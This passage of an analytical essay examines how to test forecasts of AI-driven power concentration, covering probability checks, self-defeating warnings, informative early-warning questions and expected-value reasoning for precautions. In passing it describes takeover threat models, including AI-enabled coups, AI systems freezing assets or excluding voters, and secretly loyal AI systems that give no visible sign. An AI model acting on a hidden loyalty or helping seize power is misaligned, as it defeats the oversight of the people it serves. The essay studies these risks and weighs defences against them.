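The writer also lists what would change the forecast. The writer would worry less if strong limits on lobbying were adopted before 2027, or if a court or regulator broke up a major AI company before it became dominant. The writer would worry more if the companies' lobbying spending kept more than tripling each year for two more years. That last criterion is a good test because American companies have to report what they spend on lobbying.

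Some of the other criteria are much vaguer. For example, the writer would become more pessimistic if no international mechanisms for coordinating on AI appeared by 2026, but a reader can't tell whether that year's talks between the United States and China count. The post also doesn't say how much any of these events would change the estimate.

The closing date is a bigger problem because the writer would not be surprised if the dates were wrong by three to five years, so "around 2027" could mean any time from 2022 to 2032. If a law passed in 2030 and worked, the writer could still say that the window had closed later than expected. Since people can observe a failed attempt but not the closing of a window, a testable version would be that no limit on lobbying passed after 2027 will reduce AI companies' lobbying expenses by a quarter within three years.

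The probabilities also need checking. The writer gives a 55 to 65 percent chance that within twenty years, ten or fewer organisations will control over 60 percent of the world's economic power in a way that democracy can't reverse. The writer also assigns 15, 10, 10 and 15 percent to four developments that could prevent this. If these are alternatives to the main forecast, the total is 105 to 115 percent. They might overlap with it, but then the writer needed to state by how much.

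### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A published theory can change what people do. *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) gives the example of an economist who predicts a glut of wheat and a fall in its price. Farmers believe the prediction and plant something else, so the price rises. A warning about AI might likewise lead people to prevent what it predicts, as its writer would hope.

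Sometimes a forecaster can allow for the reaction. Suppose a developer would reach 70 percent of its market if nobody saw this coming. For every point by which a public forecast exceeds 40 percent, customers and regulators take half a point away:

actual share = 70 − 0.5 × (forecast − 40)

People's reaction to a published forecast can change the outcome. In this case, a forecast of 70 percent would lead to a share of 55 percent, but a forecast of 60 percent would lead to 60 percent and so be correct. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved that a correct forecast must exist if the quantity has upper and lower limits and people's reaction changes without sudden jumps as the forecast changes.

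Harel argues that reactions to forecasts often do jump. Suppose regulators will break up the developer if its forecast share is above 50 percent, leaving it with 30 percent, and will otherwise let it grow to 70 percent. Then no public forecast of its share can be right. People may also respond in unforeseen ways, like an engineer who invents a method of deflecting an asteroid because physicists announced that it would hit Earth. In the regulators' case, the forecaster can still publish two conditional predictions, 70 percent without a break-up and 30 percent with one, and people can check the one whose condition comes true.

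These possibilities give anyone whose forecast failed the excuse that people reacted to the warning. Harel's account suggests checking this excuse against the theory's predictions about the same quantity from before people believed the theory. If those were also wrong, the reaction probably doesn't explain the later failure. If they were right, the excuse is more believable, but the theorist still has to show that people acted because of the warning and that their actions were enough to change the result.

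Warnings can also help cause what they describe. Hadshar notes that publicity about power grabs might give ambitious people ideas, or start a scramble in which each side tries to seize power before the others.

### Events nobody can wait for

To test a theory of irreversible takeover, forecasters need earlier events that are more likely if the theory is true than if it is false, because the takeover itself would come too late to be a useful test.

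The best questions are not always about the most dramatic events. Suppose theory A implies a 1 percent chance that someone will use AI to carry out a military coup by 2028, and theory B a 0.1 percent chance. A coup would raise theory A's credibility from 50 to 91 percent. But it almost certainly won't happen, and its absence would hardly change anything, so the expected change in credibility is only about 0.45 points. For the question about revenue it is

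0.475 × 23.7 + 0.525 × 21.4 ≈ 22.5 points

where 0.475 is the average of the two theories' probabilities of a yes. By this measure, the dull question is fifty times more informative.

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) used a similar idea to find early signs of human extinction caused by AI. The researchers asked 21 specialists and three superforecasters which events would change their estimates of that risk, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then judged how likely each event was and how much it would change their own estimates. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times more informative than popular AI questions on two forecasting sites.

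One of the study's most informative questions was about power. The answer is yes if, by 2030, AI systems in any country do one of several things, such as freezing assets that affect at least 1 percent of the population for over a year, or keeping at least 5 percent of voting-age citizens out of a national election. These thresholds are much easier to judge than "disempowerment". Yet the question scored only 3.55 percent of the maximum, so even a good early sign would leave most of the uncertainty unresolved. The study was also small and concerned extinction, so its questions might be more or less useful for theories about human rulers.

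Other early signs could come from individual steps in Hadshar's argument. When she wrote the profile, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 30 percent chance that a G20 country would deploy a lethal weapon system with no human in control by 2030. Such a deployment would make an automated coup more feasible, but it wouldn't show that anyone was planning one. A secretly loyal AI system might give no sign, so a lack of visible trouble is weak evidence against that route unless outsiders have been able to inspect the systems.

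### Acting on a small probability

A theory can be improbable and still justify precautions. If an outcome has probability p and would cause a loss L, a measure that removes a fraction r of the risk is worth up to

p × r × L

If people have a 4 percent chance of permanently losing political power, a measure that removes a quarter of that risk is worth up to 1 percent of the loss. The loss would be enormous, so even 1 percent of it could justify a great deal. If the chance is 0.4 percent, the same measure is worth a tenth as much. Testing the theory therefore still matters after people have decided to take precautions, because the result affects how much they should give up for them.

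This step is necessary even when the possible loss is enormous. If we treat the loss as practically infinite, any story with some chance of being true would justify any sacrifice, including stories that support opposite policies. For example, the risk of catastrophe could also justify leaving AI to a single developer, which would face less pressure to neglect safety and could keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats neither concentrated nor widespread access to AI as automatically safe.

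Precautions can also shift power to someone else. The 80,000 Hours profile warns that stronger government oversight of AI companies might make it easier for officials to seize power. Suppose oversight cuts the chance of a takeover by a company from 2 to 1 percent but raises the chance of one by officials from 1.5 to 3 percent. The total rises from 3.5 to 4 percent, but someone who estimated only the risk from companies would call the policy a success.

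This is a good reason to start with measures that work against more than one possible winner. Hadshar suggests checking AI systems for secret loyalties and protecting employees who report wrongdoing. Both measures would make it harder for executives or officials to seize power. If theory B turned out to be right, they would also be much easier to undo than the break-up of a company.
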